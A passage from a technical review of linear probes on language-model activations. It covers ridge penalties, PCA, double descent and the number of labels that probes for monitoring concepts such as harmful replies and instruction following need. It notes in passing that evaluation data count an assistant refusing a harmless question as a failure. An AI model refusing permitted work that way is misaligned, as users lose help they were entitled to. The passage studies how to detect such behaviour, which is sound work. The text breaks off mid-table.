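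| 40,960 | 97.6% | 97.0% |

As the number of labelled examples grows, the error of least squares falls, rises to a peak at $n = d$ and then falls again. This pattern, called double descent, also appears when the number of examples stays fixed and the number of dimensions grows.

At the peak, only one weight vector fits every label. Some combinations of the dimensions barely vary in the training sample, so the probe has to put very large weights on them to fit the last few labels, and those weights amplify the noise in new activations. With far fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit and the probe can use a short one. With far more examples, it no longer has to fit each label exactly.

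A ridge penalty removes the peak by limiting this amplification. Put the training activations in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $y$. The ridge solution is

$$\hat w = X^\top\big(XX^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1}y.$$

Without the penalty, the inverse scales each eigenvector of $XX^\top$ with eigenvalue $e$ by $1/e$, and the smallest eigenvalue is almost zero near $n = d$. With the penalty, the factor is $1/(e+\lambda)$, which never exceeds $1/\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows, the inverse approaches a multiple of the identity, so $\hat w$ approaches the direction of $X^\top y$. For balanced classes, this is the class-mean direction, whose accuracy has no peak. When the noise is equal in every direction, no finite penalty beats this limit on average. When the noise is uneven, a moderate penalty often beats it because the probe can make some use of the covariance.

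The collapse to 50% is specific to the squared loss. With 4,096 examples in 4,096 dimensions, many hyperplanes still separate the classes, and a maximum-margin probe can choose a good one. Chatterji and Long nevertheless saw error fall when they raised the number of simulated dimensions above the number of examples, which they point out is a form of double descent. Reducing the data to principal components does not always prevent double descent. Tang and colleagues cite Xu and Hsu (2019), who found it in regression on principal components as the number of retained components grew.

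### What the penalty does to a logistic probe

Most people train logistic probes rather than least-squares ones, and the accuracy of a ridge-penalised logistic probe has no simple formula. Gao and colleagues analyse it by adapting a 2019 theorem by Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi. They assume that activations follow a single Gaussian distribution with the same variance in every direction, and that labels are random, with log-odds proportional to an activation's position along a true direction $u$. They also assume that the number of examples $n$ and the width $d$ grow together at a fixed ratio $n/d$, and that the penalty is positive.

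They split the fitted weight vector into a signal part, of length $a$ along $u$, and a noise part, of length $r$ perpendicular to it. As $n$ and $d$ grow, $a$ and $r$ settle at values that depend only on $n/d$, the penalty $\lambda$ and the signal strength $\kappa$, which is the standard deviation of the log-odds. These values solve a system of three equations, which the theorem assumes to have a unique solution. With $p(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $Z$ a standard normal variable, the accuracy on new data is

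$$\mathbb{E}\Big[p(\kappa Z)\,\Phi\big(\tfrac{a}{r}Z\big) + \big(1-p(\kappa Z)\big)\big(1-\Phi\big(\tfrac{a}{r}Z\big)\big)\Big].$$

In this expression, accuracy depends on the probe only through the ratio $a/r$. Accuracy is 50% when the ratio is zero and approaches the best achievable by any rule as the ratio grows. The cosine between the probe and the true direction is $a/\sqrt{a^2+r^2}$, and the cosine between two probes trained on independent samples is roughly the square of that. For the class-mean probe, $a/r = s\sqrt{n/d}$.

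A stronger penalty shortens the weight vector, but shortening alone doesn't change the vector's direction, so every classification at a threshold of zero stays the same. A stronger penalty improves accuracy only if it shrinks the noise part of the vector by a larger proportion than the signal part. Accuracy therefore need not rise or fall steadily with $\lambda$, and an intermediate value may be best. The theory gives no formula for the best value. Gao and colleagues call their theory explanatory rather than prescriptive, and they choose $\lambda$ on validation data.

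They also checked the prediction that accuracy depends on $n/d$. In 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, they trained probes on six different fractions of the data and compared the accuracies with a predictor based on the theory. The median correlation was 0.90. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they report the best correlation over a range of penalties, and because the width $d$ was constant within each combination, so only $n$ varied. Any rising curve would have correlated well with the results, including one that depended on $n$ alone.

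The theory's assumption that all directions have equal variance is a bigger limitation. Standardising each coordinate, as Gao and colleagues do, leaves the correlations between coordinates, so some directions can still vary far more than others. A ridge penalty makes the probe rely more on those high-variance directions, and the theory cannot describe that effect. In the example with 96 high-variance directions, accuracy was either 96% or 52%, depending on which directions encoded the property.

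### Class means against discriminative probes

Logistic regression is a discriminative method, meaning it models the label given the activation. A generative method models the activations of each class and derives the boundary from those models. Naive Bayes is a generative classifier that treats the coordinates as independent within each class. If the noise in each coordinate is Gaussian with the same variance in both classes, naive Bayes is equivalent to dividing each coordinate by its within-class standard deviation and then applying the class-mean probe.

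Ng and Jordan showed that, with unlimited data, logistic regression makes at most as many errors as naive Bayes. But logistic regression may need on the order of $d$ examples to get close to its limiting accuracy, while naive Bayes can get close to its own with on the order of $\log d$. The logarithm arises because naive Bayes estimates each coordinate separately. It has only $2d$ class averages to estimate, and the chance that any given one is badly off falls exponentially with $n$. In experiments on 15 small datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each, they found support for two regimes, in which naive Bayes was ahead at first and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the training set grew.

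The $\log d$ result depends on the strong assumption that a fixed share of the coordinates differ between the classes by at least a fixed amount. Ng and Jordan require this because small errors in thousands of averages can add up. In the equal-noise model, the assumption makes $s^2$ grow in proportion to $d$, which cancels the $d$ in the class-mean formula, and the accuracy ceiling approaches 100% as $d$ grows. But a property that the best linear probe predicts with 90% accuracy has $s \approx 1.3$ at any width, so when the noise is equal in every direction, the number of labels a class-mean probe needs still grows in proportion to $d$.

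Their proof also treats logistic regression as the linear rule with the fewest training errors, which nobody computes in practice. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) gives similar results for the ordinary logistic loss, under weaker assumptions. Its bound on the excess loss of logistic regression shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$.

*Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) seems to strengthen the case for ignoring correlations. It compares naive Bayes with Fisher's rule, $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$, using the pseudo-inverse of the estimated covariance when there are too few examples to invert it. As $d/n$ grows without limit, the worst-case error of Fisher's rule tends to 50%, but naive Bayes keeps a useful guarantee as long as $\log d$ is small compared with $n$.

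This happens even when the true covariance is the identity matrix. The pseudo-inverse keeps only the directions that the training noise spans, and a random subspace of about $n$ dimensions contains only about $n/d$ of the squared length of the mean difference. With 100 labels, a width of 4,096 and $s = 2$, the equal-noise calculation gives 54% accuracy for this rule and 72% for the class-mean probe. *Supervised Classification Using Sparse Fisher's LDA* (2013) explains that the argument depends on the low rank of the pseudo-inverse and does not apply to covariance estimates whose eigenvalues are all positive. The result therefore does not count against ridge penalties, which make all the eigenvalues positive by adding $\lambda I$ to the estimate.

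To obtain their guarantee for naive Bayes, Bickel and Levina restrict the possible class means and shrink the estimated means, because the noise in plain averages would otherwise build up across the dimensions. The guarantee also weakens as $K$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, increases. For classes four standard deviations apart, the guaranteed accuracy is 97.7% when $K = 1$ but only 76% when $K = 30$, roughly the value of $K$ that they estimate for a leukaemia dataset. Naive Bayes still did much better than Fisher's rule on those data. If every pair of coordinates has the same positive correlation, $K$ grows with the number of dimensions and the guarantee falls to chance. Activations in which one shared direction dominates would come close to this case.

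*Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) draws the usual lesson from Ng and Jordan, that naive Bayes should beat logistic regression only when samples are small. How small depends on how much accuracy a classifier gains by using the correlations between features. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) shows that, on standardised coordinates, naive Bayes can match Fisher's rule only if the difference between the class means is an eigenvector of the correlation matrix. In one of its examples, with all parameters known exactly, naive Bayes has an error of 30.9% and Fisher's rule 6.7%.

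Naive Bayes cannot exceed 69.1% accuracy in that example, however many labels it has. But Fisher's rule has to estimate the correlations, and at a width of 4,096 it has the same error peak as unpenalised least squares. Once $n$ exceeds $d$, the least-squares formula also applies to correlated noise. By that formula, Fisher's rule passes 69.1% at about 4,800 labels and reaches 90% at about 20,000.

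## Theory of principal component reduction: what is gained and lost

Training a probe on $m$ principal components instead of all $d$ dimensions leaves fewer directions in which noise can build up, but the probe can no longer use information about the property that lies outside those components. The equal-noise Gaussian model shows how these two effects trade off.

### A projection fixed in advance

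Suppose a researcher picks $m$ orthogonal directions without using the labelled examples, and these directions contain a fraction $\rho$ of the squared length of $\mu$. Projecting onto them replaces $d$ with $m$ and $s^2$ with $\rho s^2$, so the accuracy of a class-mean probe becomes

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{s\sqrt{\rho}}{\sqrt{1 + m/(n\rho s^2)}}\right).$$

This is again an original calculation about an idealised model. For $d = 4{,}096$, $m = 64$ and $s = 2$ it gives:

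| Labelled examples | Full width | Projection, $\rho = 0.9$ | Projection, $\rho = 0.25$ | Random projection, $\rho = 1/64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72.5% | 96.0% | 78.3% | 53.0% |
| 1,000 | 92.0% | 97.0% | 83.4% | 57.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.2% | 97.1% | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Unlimited | 97.7% | 97.1% | 84.1% | 59.9% |

A full-width probe would need about 3,300 labels to match a probe trained with 100 labels on a projection that keeps 90% of the signal. Even a projection that keeps only a quarter of the signal helps at 100 labels, but by 1,000 labels the projected probe does worse than the full-width probe.

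To find where the advantage ends, square the numbers inside $\Phi$ for the two probes and compare them. The projected probe is more accurate when $\rho^2(ns^2 + d) > \rho n s^2 + m$, which means when $n$ is below

$$n^* = \frac{\rho^2 d - m}{s^2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

This is 256 labels for $\rho = 0.25$ and about 9,000 for $\rho = 0.9$.

If $\rho$ is at most $\sqrt{m/d}$, which is one eighth here, then $n^*$ is zero or negative and projecting never helps. A random projection keeps only about $m/d$ of the squared length, or one sixty-fourth. Since $m/d$ is below $\sqrt{m/d}$ whenever $m$ is below $d$, a random projection does not help at any number of labels. Reducing the dimension helps only if the retained directions contain much more than their share of the signal. For regression with more dimensions than examples, *Dimensionality reduction, regularization, and generalization in overparameterized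 regressions* (2020) likewise finds that PCA has a smaller bias than random Gaussian projection.

*High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (2008) makes a related argument for selecting individual features, because the noise in thousands of estimated class averages can otherwise make a classifier no better than random guessing.

Projecting also makes the probe's direction more stable, but not necessarily more accurate. With $\rho = 0.25$ and 1,000 labels, two projected probes trained on separate samples have a cosine of 0.94, against 0.49 for two probes at full width. Yet the projected probes are about 61 degrees from the true direction, while the full-width probes are 45 degrees from it. The projected probes agree because they are restricted to the same 64 directions, which miss three quarters of the signal.

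When the noise is uneven, how much PCA helps depends on the probe. In the example with 96 directions of variance 10 and 4,000 of variance 0.1, suppose the property lies along a high-variance direction. Dropping the 4,000 low-variance directions lowers $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ only from 9,640 to 9,600, so a class-mean probe with 100 labels scores 96% with or without the projection. For a probe that rescales every direction to unit noise variance, the same projection raises accuracy from 72% to 96%. PCA therefore helps most when the probe would otherwise give low-variance directions a lot of weight.

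### When sample components find the right direction

The discussion so far has treated the directions as fixed, but PCA has to estimate them from a sample. Green and Romanov (2024) warn in *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression* that a property can depend entirely on the population's top components but not at all on the sample's.

The two-class example shows when this happens. In the equal-noise model, every direction has variance $\sigma^2$ except the direction of $\mu$, where the gap between the classes raises the total variance to $\sigma^2(1+s^2)$. Statisticians call a direction that stands out like this a spike. Let $N$ be the number of examples used for PCA, which need no labels. As $N$ and $d$ grow in proportion, the squared cosine between the top sample component and $\mu$ approaches

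$$c = \frac{1 - d/(Ns^4)}{1 + d/(Ns^2)} \quad \text{if } N > d/s^4,$$

and zero otherwise. This is a special case of a formula that Green and Romanov give for spiked data. It does not require the activations to be Gaussian along the spike, so it covers a mixture of two classes.

At $d = 4{,}096$ and $s = 2$, the threshold is 256 examples. With fewer examples, some directions in the sample vary more than the true direction by chance, and the top component is nearly perpendicular to $\mu$. If the classes are half as far apart, the threshold is 4,096.

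The denominator of $c$ also appears in the squared cosine of a class-mean probe trained on $N$ labelled examples, which is $1/(1 + d/(Ns^2))$. The numerator is therefore the price of not having labels:

| Examples | Angle from $\mu$, top component without labels | Angle from $\mu$, class-mean probe with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 90° | 73° |
| 1,000 | 53° | 45° |
| 10,000 | 20° | 18° |

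With 10,000 unlabelled examples, PCA finds the direction almost as well as if all 10,000 were labelled, and a few labels are enough to tell which end is positive. With 100 examples, PCA fails to find the direction, but using the averages of the labelled classes still gives 72% accuracy.

This example favours PCA because only the property varies more than the noise. In a language model, topic, length and many other features may vary more than the property. The property may then be the fiftieth component, and a researcher who doesn't know which component it is has to keep at least the first fifty to include it.

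### How many components to keep

*Optimal Representation Size* also models the labelled stage. It fits PCA to $N$ unlabelled examples and the probe to a separate set of $n$ labelled examples. The probe uses unpenalised least squares on the top $m$ components to predict a number $y$, which equals $w_* \cdot x$ plus label noise of variance $\eta^2$. The activations are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction except one, which has variance $\tau$. The theorems give the exact error in the limit where $d$, $N$, $n$ and $m$ all grow in proportion. They also allow the strong direction to differ between the two datasets, but the formulas are simplest when it is the same.

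One of the three parts of the error in the weights is the missing signal, the part of $w_*$ that the fitted weights cannot recover. It includes everything in $w_*$ outside the retained components. When $m > n$, it also includes some of what lies inside them, because $n$ examples cannot determine more than $n$ weights.

The leaked signal arises because sample components only approximate the true ones. Suppose that $w_*$ lies along the strong direction, that $\tau = 5$, and that the probe uses a single component that captures half of that direction's squared length. The coordinate along this component is correlated with the half that PCA discarded, so least squares gives it extra weight to compensate. In units of $\lVert w_*\rVert^2$, this raises the squared error of the weights from 0.50 to 0.72, which makes them harder to interpret, but lowers the prediction error caused by the missing signal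 from 1.50 to 0.83.

The third part is variance. Label noise, and any discarded signal that doesn't leak, act as random error in the fit. Their combined variance is multiplied by $m/(n-m)$ when $m < n$ and by $n/(m-n)$ when $m > n$. The double-descent peak is therefore at $m = n$, and a researcher can avoid it by choosing $m$ far from $n$.

With unlimited unlabelled data the leak disappears. For $m < n$, the mean squared error on new examples then simplifies to

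$$\frac{\eta^2 + (1-\rho)\lVert w_*\rVert^2}{1 - m/n},$$

where $\rho$ is now the share of $\lVert w_*\rVert^2$ inside the retained components. Adding components lowers the numerator by recovering signal, but it also lowers the denominator. Let $B$ be the part of $\lVert w_*\rVert^2$ that lies outside the strong direction. Once there are more labels than dimensions, keeping every component is best if

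$$n > d\left(1 + \frac{\eta^2}{B}\right),$$

and keeping only the strong one is best otherwise. If the whole signal lies along the strong direction, $B$ is zero and extra components never help.

For example, suppose $d = 500$, $\tau = 5$ and $\lVert w_*\rVert^2 = 9\eta^2$, with three quarters of that squared length along the strong direction. Keeping one component gives lower error than keeping all 500 up to about 720 labels, and higher error beyond that. At 300 labels, the error is $3.3\eta^2$ with one component and $4.6\eta^2$ with all 500. At 1,000 labels, the errors are $3.2\eta^2$ and $2.0\eta^2$.

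When unlabelled data are limited, *Optimal Representation Size* finds three regimes for a signal that lies wholly along the strong direction:

- With few examples of either kind, it is best to keep nearly all components, because PCA cannot reliably identify the useful ones.
- With many unlabelled and few labelled examples, it is best to keep only a few.
- With many labelled examples, it is best to keep nearly all again, because the labels are enough to fit every weight.

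We can use the paper's approximate boundaries to put numbers on these regimes, keeping $d = 500$, $\tau = 5$ and $\lVert w_*\rVert^2 = 9\eta^2$. With 100 labels, a probe on one component beats a probe on the full width once there are about 120 unlabelled examples. With 300 labels, this takes about 460. PCA starts to find the strong direction at 31 unlabelled examples. Between 31 and 120, the top component contains some signal, but a probe with 100 labels still does better without the projection.

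More unlabelled data raise the number of labels at which discarding components stops helping, from about 990 with 1,000 unlabelled examples to about 1,800 with 3,000.

Noisier labels and a stronger or better-aligned spike also favour keeping fewer components. The formulas closely match simulations at a width of 500, and the same paper's experiments on language models show a broadly similar pattern. But real activations have many directions of unequal variance, not just one strong one, so the regimes are a better guide than the exact boundaries between them.

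### Principal components of the labelled examples themselves

Many researchers have no separate unlabelled set, so they fit PCA on the same $n$ activations they use to train the probe. These activations vary along at most $n-1$ directions. With 200 labels, reducing 4,096 dimensions to 199 by keeping every component therefore does not protect the probe against overfitting.

Projecting onto all $n-1$ principal components leaves a ridge-penalised probe's predictions exactly the same, whether it uses the squared or the logistic loss. Any weight vector is the sum of a part within the span of the centred training activations and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part adds the same constant to every training score, which the offset can cancel, so it doesn't improve the fit. But it lengthens the weight vector, so the ridge penalty sets it to zero. The best weight vector therefore lies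 in the span of the components, and projecting onto them preserves its length and all its scores. A class-mean probe's predictions are also unchanged, and any labelling remains separable, as Cover's theorem implies.

Things change if the researcher rescales the components to unit variance. This is called whitening, and it is easy to do by accident, because many people standardise their features as a matter of routine. Put the whitened training examples in the rows of a matrix with $n-1$ columns. The columns are orthogonal, each has squared length $n$, and each sums to zero. Adding a column of ones makes a square matrix whose columns are all orthogonal with squared length $n$, and the rows of such a matrix must be orthogonal with squared length $n$ too. Removing the ones again leaves

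$$z_i \cdot z_i = n-1, \qquad z_i \cdot z_j = -1 \ \text{ for } i \ne j,$$

so the distance between any two training examples is exactly $\sqrt{2n}$. With 200 examples, every pair is 20 apart, whatever the network and whatever the text. The training set no longer contains any information about which examples resemble each other.

The ridge penalty also stops being useful, because it affects only the length of the weight vector. All positive examples are now interchangeable, and so are all negative ones, so by symmetry every ridge-penalised probe points along the difference between the whitened class means. In the original coordinates, this is the direction that least squares finds without a penalty, so whitening brings back the collapse near $n = d$, even for a class-mean probe.

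Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, reach a similar conclusion for a general class of models that includes neural networks with a fully connected first layer. They prove that such models can generalise only from the similarities between examples, and that whitening can reduce or prevent generalisation by removing this information. Whitening the training and test examples together makes a linear probe fail completely if there are no more than $d+1$ examples in total. Every test example is then equally far from every training example, so a probe fitted on the training examples gives every test example the same score.

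Keeping fewer than $n-1$ components does change the probe, but the best number to keep, $m$, is not obvious. Green and Romanov studied regression on the components of the labelled data when the signal lies entirely in a few top components of the population. They found that the best choice was a few sample components, all of them, or some fraction in between, depending on the sample size, the strength of the top population components and the label noise. Keeping all of them can be best even when the signal is this simple, because the top sample components may miss part of it.

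Fitting PCA on separate, unlabelled data is only sometimes better than fitting it on the labelled data. *Optimal Representation Size* compared the two in simulations with a width of 500. When the signal lay entirely along the strong direction, separate data worked better if there were more unlabelled than labelled examples, and the labelled data worked better otherwise. When only half of the signal's squared length lay along that direction, separate data worked better only with many unlabelled and few labelled examples.

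### Hard truncation against ridge shrinkage

PCA followed by least squares and ridge regression both adjust the least-squares weight on each component. PCA multiplies it by 1 or 0. Ridge regression multiplies it by

$$\frac{v_j}{v_j + \lambda},$$

where $v_j$ is the variance of component $j$ in the training data and $\lambda$ is a penalty added to the average squared error. A component with variance $9\lambda$ keeps 90% of its weight, one with variance $\lambda$ keeps half, and one with variance $\lambda/9$ keeps 10%.

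*A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression* (Dhillon, Foster and colleagues, 2011) compares ridge regression with a rule that keeps only the components whose variance is at least $\lambda$. For any $\lambda$, the excess squared error of this rule is at most four times that of ridge regression.

The proof treats each component separately. With label noise of variance $\eta^2$, each retained component adds $\eta^2/n$ in variance. Ridge regression multiplies that variance by the square of its shrinkage factor. The factor is at least one half when $v_j \ge \lambda$, so at least a quarter of the variance remains. Dropping a component adds all of its signal to the error. Ridge regression shrinks such a component by more than half, so it adds at least a quarter as much error.

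The reverse guarantee does not hold. Dhillon and colleagues give an example in which one direction has more variance than all the others and contains the whole signal. Ridge regression needs a weak penalty to preserve that signal and a strong one to suppress the noise in thousands of other directions, and no single $\lambda$ does both. If we set the variance to 16 in the signal direction and 1 in 4,096 others, their formula gives ridge regression about 350 times the excess error of the best truncation, even with the best possible penalty. Truncation with a variance cutoff between 1 and 16 keeps the signal direction and removes the others.

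This result depends on two conditions, so it doesn't show that truncation is always the safer choice. First, Dhillon and colleagues measure the error on the training inputs with fresh label noise. This removes the main weakness of PCA, that the sample components may point in the wrong directions for new inputs. Second, they use the squared loss, so the factor of four guarantees nothing about the accuracy of a logistic probe. In their experiments on simulated data and two real datasets, with 241 and 117 dimensions, truncation was often better than ridge regression and never more than four times worse. Dicker, Foster and Hsu (2016) use a different theory in *Kernel ridge vs. principal component regression* and similarly conclude that regression on principal components can exploit a favourable signal better than ridge regression can.

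Truncation drops some components and can also unintentionally shrink the weights on those it keeps. *De-floored Principal Component Regression* (Zhao, 2026) shows that many weak directions together can inflate the variance of every retained sample component by roughly the sum of the weak variances divided by $n$. Least squares on the components divides by this inflated variance, so its weights come out too small.

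In the example with 4,000 directions of variance 0.1, the weak variances sum to 400. With 200 labels, they add about 2 to the variance of each strong component. A component whose variance would otherwise be 10 gets $10/12$, or 83%, of its proper weight. A ridge penalty of 2 would produce the same shrinkage, and Zhao proves that in some settings no choice of $m$ can remove it. He suggests subtracting an estimate of the inflation, such as the average variance of the discarded components. This correction matters most for probes that predict a quantity. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor would not affect a classifier with its threshold at zero, but weaker components shrink more than stronger ones.

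Researchers can also train a ridge probe on the retained components. An appendix to *Optimal Representation Size* extends the theorems to this case. A stronger penalty shrinks the range of sample sizes for which dropping components helps, because it already removes the double-descent peak that truncation would avoid. That range lies between two regimes in which it is best to keep nearly all components, and it disappears when the penalty is strong enough. A comparison between PCA and no PCA therefore depends heavily on whether the full-width probe had a well-chosen penalty. If it had no penalty, a ridge penalty might have provided the same improvement as PCA.

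### When the signal has low variance

All the arguments for PCA assume that the property lies mostly in high-variance directions. Some textbooks advised dropping low-variance components on the grounds that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean", as Mosteller and Tukey put it. Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, objected to this assumption and gave four examples in which low-variance components were important for predicting the response.

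The clearest example is predicting the height of the cloud base above an airport. This height depends on humidity, which meteorologists can gauge from the difference between the air temperature and the dewpoint, the temperature at which the air would be saturated. The two temperatures usually rise and fall together, so most of the variance is in their sum. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966–73, the last principal component was roughly the difference between them. It accounted for only 0.4% of the variance but was easily the best predictor of cloud height. In one of Jolliffe's other examples, from chemical engineering, an important component accounted for 0.06%.

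These datasets had ten or fewer variables, so we can't infer from them how often this happens in activations with thousands of dimensions. But it could easily happen there. If two features of a text usually occur together and the property is the difference between them, PCA will put the property in a low-variance component.

Jolliffe defends the older practice of judging components by their association with the outcome instead of their variance. With few labels, this brings back the risk of overfitting. For 100 labelled examples, the squared correlations between the labels and the 99 components sum to exactly 1, even if the labels are random. With random labels, the best component typically has a correlation of nearly 0.3 with them. Choosing components this way uses the labels, so it has to be done using only the training data.

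Green and Romanov describe their theory as a middle path in this dispute. Their formulas allow the signal to lie anywhere in the spectrum, and the best number of components depends on where it lies. When labels are scarce, a probe has trouble using a low-variance direction even without PCA. In the example with 96 high-variance directions, a class-mean probe trained on 100 labels reached only 52% accuracy on a property along a low-variance direction. Dropping that direction would therefore lower accuracy by two percentage points, but by more than forty with a million labels.

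Classification has one advantage over Jolliffe's regressions, because the gap between the classes adds variance. In that example, a low-variance direction with $s = 2$ and balanced classes has a total variance of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for its neighbours. Given enough unlabelled data, it becomes the 97th component, so the reduction retains the property with 97 components but loses it entirely with 96.

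This advantage mostly disappears for rare properties. If a share $\pi$ of examples is positive, the difference between the classes adds variance equal to $4\pi(1-\pi)s^2$ times the noise variance. In the equal-noise model at a width of 4,096, PCA can begin to find a balanced property with $s = 2$ from 256 unlabelled examples, but it needs about 163,000 if only 1% of examples are positive. Engineers who build monitors for rare behaviour therefore have particular reason to doubt that the top components of ordinary text will contain that behaviour.

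## Learning-curve experiments: how many labels probes on language models need

In the Gaussian model with equal noise in 4,096 directions and classes four standard deviations apart, a class-mean probe needs about 5,700 labels to come within a percentage point of its best accuracy. Probes on real language models often get close to their best accuracy with a few hundred labels, and sometimes with a few dozen.

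### Ninety labels in 663,552 dimensions

Language models that act as agents can call tools such as a calculator or a search engine, and they often do so when they could have answered unaided. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested whether a probe can predict when a model needs the tool. They made six models answer every task without tools, and labelled a task positive if the model failed. As input to the probe they took the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and joined all layers into one long vector. They then trained ridge-penalised logistic probes on 90 to 900 tasks and measured AUROC on 2,250 others:

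| Model | Input dimensions | 90 labels | 225 labels | 450 labels | 900 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59,392 | 0.813 | 0.872 | 0.880 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94,720 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 135,168 | 0.823 | 0.885 | 0.914 | 0.927 |
| Qwen3-14B | 209,920 | 0.882 | 0.929 | 0.937 | 0.957 |
| Qwen3-32B | 332,800 | 0.887 | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 663,552 | 0.826 | 0.908 | 0.916 | 0.936 |

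Most of the improvement came early. Going from 90 to 225 labels raised the probes' scores by 0.03 to 0.08, while doubling from 450 to 900 raised them by only 0.01 to 0.02. With 900 labels, the probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.96 within each level of difficulty, so they were not just telling easy tasks from hard ones.

The input for Llama-3.3-70B has eleven times as many dimensions as the input for Qwen3-1.7B, yet its probe did slightly better with 90 labels. The class-mean formula suggests why the number of dimensions matters so little. For AUROC it becomes

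$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\, s}{\sqrt{1 + D/(n s^2)}}\right),$$

where $s$ is the separation of the classes and $D$ is the effective dimension, which weights each direction by its variance. Two measured points are enough to solve for both unknowns. For Llama-3.3-70B, the results at 90 and 900 labels give $s \approx 1.2$ and $D \approx 280$. The formula then predicts 0.890 at 225 labels and 0.919 at 450, where Sun and colleagues measured 0.908 and 0.916. For the other five models, $D$ comes out between about 95 and 220.

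This is an original and rough calculation, since the probes were logistic and real activations are not Gaussian. But it fits the idea that noise builds up in these probes as if the activations had a few hundred dimensions at most. The ridge penalty is only a small part of the explanation. With a penalty 10,000 times weaker, the probes trained on 900 labels lost just 0.01 to 0.03. (Sun and colleagues report that comparison on the test tasks. If they also chose the penalty there, their figures are slightly optimistic.)

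The test tasks came from the same 15 puzzle families as the training tasks, which made the problem easier. Sun and colleagues also trained probes for Qwen3-4B on 250 questions from each of five ordinary question-answering datasets. AUROC on held-out questions from the same dataset ranged from 0.64 to 0.84, compared with 0.926 on their own benchmark with 225 labels.

### Curves for three monitoring concepts

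Checkervarty used the same procedure for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether an assistant's reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Most of the results are for layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT, which has a width of 5,376. The probe computes a linear score for each token and combines the scores in a weighted average.

Four language models wrote the training conversations. They worked either from a general prompt, which contained a definition of the concept and one example, or from a detailed prompt, which also described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation data. Checkervarty trained probes at seven sizes from 10 to 590 conversations, usually with eight random draws per size, and tested them on 14 evaluation sets with 6,462 conversations in total. For the detailed prompt, the average AUROC over the four generators was:

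| Training conversations | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 170 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 350 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 590 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Checkervarty defines the saturation point as the smallest training size after which no further doubling adds more than 0.01. The saturation point was 110 to 170 conversations for high-stakes situations and 110 to 350 for harmful replies, depending on the generator. For instruction following, it was 350 with two of the generators, and the probes were still improving at 590 with the other two. Random variation between draws can shift each saturation point by about one step on the grid of training sizes.

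A learning curve can flatten well below the score a probe could reach on the same activations. Checkervarty trained the same kind of probe on the evaluation distributions, using cross-validation, and it reached about 0.98 for every concept. The high-stakes curve stops at 0.93 because the synthetic conversations differ from the real ones, so adding more synthetic conversations of the same kind would not close the gap.

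More data can even make a probe worse. The instruction-following probe trained on conversations that Llama-3.3-70B wrote from the general prompt reached 0.78 at 80 examples but fell to 0.71 at 590. Presumably it was getting better at a distinction that exists in the generated text but not in the evaluation data.

Probes trained on real conversations also needed more examples for instruction following than for the other two concepts. With 80 conversations, the probes scored 0.90 for high-stakes situations, 0.93 for harmful replies and 0.79 for instruction following. With 300, the instruction-following probe reached 0.97. The order of the three concepts also held on three smaller models, although on the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, no amount of the generated data produced a working instruction-following probe.

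### The half-gain size

Saturation points depend on an arbitrary threshold and on which sizes the researcher happened to test. Checkervarty therefore also fitted a smooth curve to the results for each evaluation set:

$$\text{AUROC}(n) = A_0 + \frac{A_\infty - A_0}{1 + (n_{1/2}/n)^{q}}.$$

Here $A_0$ is the starting level, $A_\infty$ is the level the curve approaches, and $q$ controls its steepness. The half-gain size $n_{1/2}$ is the number of examples that produces half the total improvement, since the denominator is 2 when $n = n_{1/2}$.

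The half-gain size describes how fast a probe learns, but it is much too small to use as the number of examples to label. Suppose a curve starts at 0.5 and approaches 0.9, with $n_{1/2} = 20$ and $q = 1$. The probe scores 0.70 with 20 examples and 0.82 with 80. It needs 180 to achieve 90% of the gain, which brings its score to 0.86.

The median half-gain size was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following. In Checkervarty's analysis of 383 curves, the evaluation set explained between 42% and 45% of the variance in the logarithm of the half-gain size, and most of that came from the concept. The generator, the probed model and the prompt together explained less than 10%. About half the variance was unexplained, much of it noise from the random draws. The individual fits are also imprecise. For a third of the curves that rose at all, the 95% interval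 for the half-gain size spans more than a factor of ten.

It would be useful to predict the half-gain size before generating any data. Checkervarty tried 118 possible predictors, including how well separated the classes are and how many principal components a probe needs for 95% of its gain. None did better than using the average for the concept. But with only 14 evaluation sets, the search could easily have missed a moderately good predictor.

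### Why the kinds of example matter more than their number

The evaluation data for instruction following contain six kinds of failure. For example, the assistant refuses a harmless question, contradicts a document the user supplied, or repeats an old answer after the user has moved on. A probe might need more examples here because each kind is hard to learn, or because examples of one kind don't help it learn the others.

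Checkervarty's coverage test separates these explanations. For each kind, it compares three learning curves on the same evaluation set. One probe trains only on examples of that kind, one trains on the full mixture, and one trains on the mixture with that kind removed. The medians for synthetic data were:

| Concept | Half-gain size, own kind only | Half-gain size, mixture | Share of the gain without the own kind |
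|---|---|---|---|
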